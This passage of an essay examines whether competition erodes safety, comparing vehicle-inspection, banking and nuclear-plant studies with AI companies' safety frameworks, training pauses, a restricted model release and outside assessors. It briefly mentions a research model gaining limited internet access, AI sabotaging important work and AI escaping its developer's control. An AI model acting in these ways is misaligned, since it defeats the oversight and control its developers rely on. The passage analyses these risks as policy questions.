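Most of the change came when a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already had competitors. They also find some evidence that misconduct eventually declines as more firms enter. That would fit Polborn's model of dangerous technologies better than Armstrong and colleagues' model. Two competitors are the worst case in Polborn's model, whereas extra teams usually add to the danger in the other.

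The Chilean firms had good reasons to stay honest, because they shared a fixed pool of drivers. If every firm was lenient, they gained nothing as a group and each risked losing its licence. In Barahona and colleagues' model, two such firms are either both honest or both lenient, as in the assurance games between AI companies. In practice, leniency appeared as soon as there was a second firm. Restraint broke down even with only a few competitors, all of whom would have benefited from it.

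Air pollution near the affected markets rose by about 20 percent, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents, even though the firms had also become more lenient about mechanical faults. One possible reason is that drivers notice bad brakes and repair them for their own safety, even if the car has been certified. The study could also have missed a small effect, since accidents have many causes. The contrast between pollution and accidents still resembles the one between catastrophic-risk and everyday safety work.

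### Banks with little to lose

Most of a bank's customers can't easily see how risky its loans are, but its owners have a reason to be careful, because they lose its future profits if it fails. Economists call the present value of those profits the bank's franchise value or charter value. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) showed how competition can remove this reason to be careful.

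Suppose a bank can earn $10 million a year from sound loans. It could instead make risky loans that have an 80 percent chance of earning $18 million and a 20 percent chance of ruining the bank, leaving depositors or their insurer with the losses. The risky loans raise this year's expected profit by 0.8 × 18 − 10 = $4.4 million. But at a discount rate of 10 percent, the bank's future profits are worth $100 million, and a 20 percent chance of losing them is an expected loss of $20 million for the owners, so they stick to sound loans.

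If competition for deposits forces the bank to pay $9 million a year more in interest, sound loans earn $1 million and successful risky loans earn $9 million. Gambling then adds 0.8 × 9 − 1 = $6.2 million to this year's expected profit. It also brings a 20% chance of losing future profits worth only $10 million, an expected loss of $2 million, so the owners now do better to gamble.

Regulators can respond by making owners put more of their own money into the bank. Hellmann and colleagues find that this works less well than it seems to, because it also reduces the bank's profits and therefore its franchise value. Combining this rule with a limit on the interest that banks may pay depositors works better, because the limit stops banks from competing away the profits that keep them careful. Similarly, in Gan's model of AI laboratories, extra safety work did far more good when a common rule also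 limited speed.

Evidence on whether competition makes banks riskier is divided. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) asked why American bank failures became a serious problem only in the 1980s, when deposit insurance had existed for half a century. The 1988 working paper of the same title used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. According to Hellmann and colleagues, Keeley found that reforms that increased competition were associated with lower franchise values and more failures.

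Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the wider evidence "mixed" and showed that concentration can also make banks riskier. For example, a bank with few competitors charges more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest may take bigger risks to pay it. Havránek and Žigraiová (2015), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection between competition and stability on average. The results depended partly on how researchers defined competition and stability.

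A later study offers stronger evidence of cause and effect. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, by Carlson, Correia and Luck, examines a late nineteenth-century rule that doubled the capital needed to open a national bank in American towns of more than 6,000 people. Towns just below and just above the limit were otherwise similar, so the rule worked almost like an experiment. In the published version, Carlson and colleagues (2022) found that banks lent more where entry was easier, which helped the local economy, but also took more risk and were more likely to default. The effect does not depend on federal deposit insurance, which did not yet exist.

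An AI company that expects a rival to destroy its business is much like the bank with $1 million of profit. It has little future to protect, so it has less to lose from a dangerous gamble. On this reasoning, a laboratory that is falling behind and running out of money should worry regulators more than a leader with a secure business. The banking studies give this prediction moderate support at best, because the careful study of one historical rule supports it but the earlier studies, on average, show almost no effect.

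### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

Nuclear power is the clearest case of safety improving under competition. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that stayed with regulated utilities, and found that safety improved after the sales.

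The reactors that changed hands had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Hausman notes that output from these plants also rose by 10 percentage points, which one might expect to cause more incidents.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated part of the analysis after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns, and no statistically significant effect when they left out 2008 and 2009. This puts the improvement in doubt, but neither study suggests that safety got worse.

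Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe plant loses money. Once built, a reactor produces electricity far more cheaply than fossil fuel plants, so every day out of service is expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs would lose $720,000 a day while shut down. Regulated utilities had less reason to worry because they could pass many of their costs on to customers.

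This incentive depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Hausman warns that the results might not hold under weaker regulation, or at a plant that is about to close and has no future profits to protect. The risk of a nuclear disaster can't be measured directly, so Hausman has to assume that it rises and falls with the number of smaller incidents. Limited liability also leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a disaster.

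The plants were not in a race, either. A reactor's owner sells electricity at the market price and can't take over the market by restarting a week early. Hausman's study is therefore good evidence that profit-seeking firms can be careful under strict supervision, but weak evidence about firms that could lose everything by coming second. It suggests that regulators could make safety more profitable for AI companies by barring a company from selling its models after a serious incident. Without such a power, the company responsible might lose too little from an accident. Trout points out that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation, so that company would bear only part of the loss.

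### How much AI companies spend on safety

The leading AI companies do not appear to publish comparable figures for the share of their staff, money or computing power that goes into safety. Such figures would also reveal little unless they separated work on catastrophic risks from everyday safety work.

OpenAI made the best-known public commitment in July 2023, when it promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised computing power and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

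Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have fallen, because the 20 percent applied only to computing power secured by July 2023. If the company's total had grown tenfold, the team would have had 2 percent of it. The episode fits the prediction that catastrophic-risk safety work loses out when today's customers compete with it for scarce resources. It is weaker evidence that rivalry between laboratories harms safety, because a laboratory without rivals could also have preferred to serve its customers. Personal conflict may also have contributed, since OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, had briefly removed the chief executive in November 2023.

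Independent ratings suggest that the companies are least prepared for the worst risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published an AI Safety Index in December 2025. No company received more than a C+ overall, or more than a D for its preparations against existential risk. The grades are expert reviewers' judgements of what companies do and disclose, not estimates of the chance of a disaster. They also can't show that competition caused the low marks, because there is no comparable AI company without competitors.

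### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two leading companies have safety policies that take competition into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it requires. A model that could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that could create new ways needs them during development too. *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI published in April 2025, added that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements".

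OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. If every company adopted such a clause, the least careful one could lower the others' standards, though not to its own level.

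How much danger a weaker safeguard adds depends on the threat. If a rival's model already helps people make biological weapons, strict safeguards at OpenAI may achieve little, because anyone OpenAI's model refuses can use the rival's. This doesn't apply to AI that escapes its developer's control, since each such system is a separate danger. If two developers each run an independent 5 percent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 percent. In that case, a rival's carelessness is, if anything, a reason for OpenAI to be more cautious.

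Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it replaced its old Responsible Scaling Policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Under the old policy, the company had committed to pause development in some circumstances, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive had told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

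Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

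| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present protections or improve them; expects to meet the recommendation | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses | Protections that would probably hold against well-funded attackers |
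| AI is in a position to sabotage important work | Publish its assessment of the risk; expects to meet the recommendation | A strong argument that AI will not do so in ways that make a global catastrophe much more likely |
| AI can replace a company's researchers or greatly speed up AI progress | Ambitious security research, full records of AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and outside review | Protections that hold against leading states and malicious insiders, including the chief executive |

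Anthropic expects to meet the first and third recommendations but says it can't guarantee that it will. The second and fourth call for security against attackers with far greater resources, which would be expensive and could slow research. The industry-wide recommendations go well beyond the company's own plan where precautions are likely to be most burdensome, as the race models would predict.

It is less clear that a unilateral pause would make the world more dangerous, as Anthropic suggests it could. In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint reduced the danger, though by much less than a common rule did. Anthropic's argument holds only if losing the careful developer's research and influence would outweigh that benefit. This could be true if Anthropic's safety research is unusually good and depends on having the most advanced models, but the company has an obvious interest in believing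 so.

The new policy also commits Anthropic to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, which is the strategy of a player in an assurance game. OpenAI's clause instead allows it to do less if a rival does less. To apply either clause, a company has to know what its competitors are doing.

Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". The company was therefore acting on what it expected its rivals to do when it gave up a costly commitment. That is good evidence that competition weakens promises about future catastrophic risks. It does not show that existing protections have weakened, and Anthropic has added requirements to publish risk reports and seek outside reviews of them.

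### Pauses and a restricted release

The companies have also held back without waiting for their rivals to do the same. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding good results. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

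These pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and some affected only part of the company's training. Epoch AI's index combines many tests of AI models, and the best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a complete stop of 25 days would set a leading developer back by about one point. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the record from OpenAI on 9 November with a lead of five points, but by 17 November Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. If rivals gained from the pauses, the advantage in released models was small and brief. The full effect may appear only in later models.

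OpenAI's pauses count against the strongest version of the claim that races undermine safety, which is that no firm can risk stopping alone. The pauses concerned control over the company's most capable systems, so they were more than a response to customers' complaints. But they were very short. The common rule in Gan's model lengthened the most dangerous period of development by 51 months, about 60 times the combined length of OpenAI's two pauses. A company willing to lose a few weeks to fix a known problem may still refuse to wait years for safety research to catch up.

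Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said the model was a leap forward in hacking ability and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. About two months later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much revenue or how many customers Anthropic lost through the delay.

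Anthropic was probably able to wait because it was ahead. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, so a two-month delay would have used up less than a third of that lead. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader takes precautions in proportion to its advantage. It would be a harder test if a company had a dangerous model and knew a rival was about to release a similar one. The restriction also addressed misuse that could have hurt customers within weeks, which gave Anthropic a stronger commercial reason to be careful than a distant catastrophe would.

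### Who chooses the assessors

Both companies have since let in outside assessors. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

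Such inspections probably don't slow the companies down much, and there is no sign yet that rivals have benefited. The main drawbacks are the staff time they take, the risk of leaks and the embarrassment of a critical report. OpenAI's announcement came a month after Anthropic's, which could mean that companies compete on openness as well as capability. But both had already promised to hire outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord in September, so OpenAI might have done the same without Anthropic's example.

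The vehicle tests suggest a danger in letting companies choose their inspectors. If many assessors come to depend on AI companies for access or income, the lenient ones may get more work, and the public would bear most of the harm from a false pass. METR, as a nonprofit, may be less exposed to this pressure than a commercial auditor, but it still needs the companies to give it access. For vehicle inspections, Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each local market to a single firm, or assigning drivers to a station and charging them if they switch. Governments could apply the second idea to AI by assigning each company an assessor and making it costly to replace one that reports problems.
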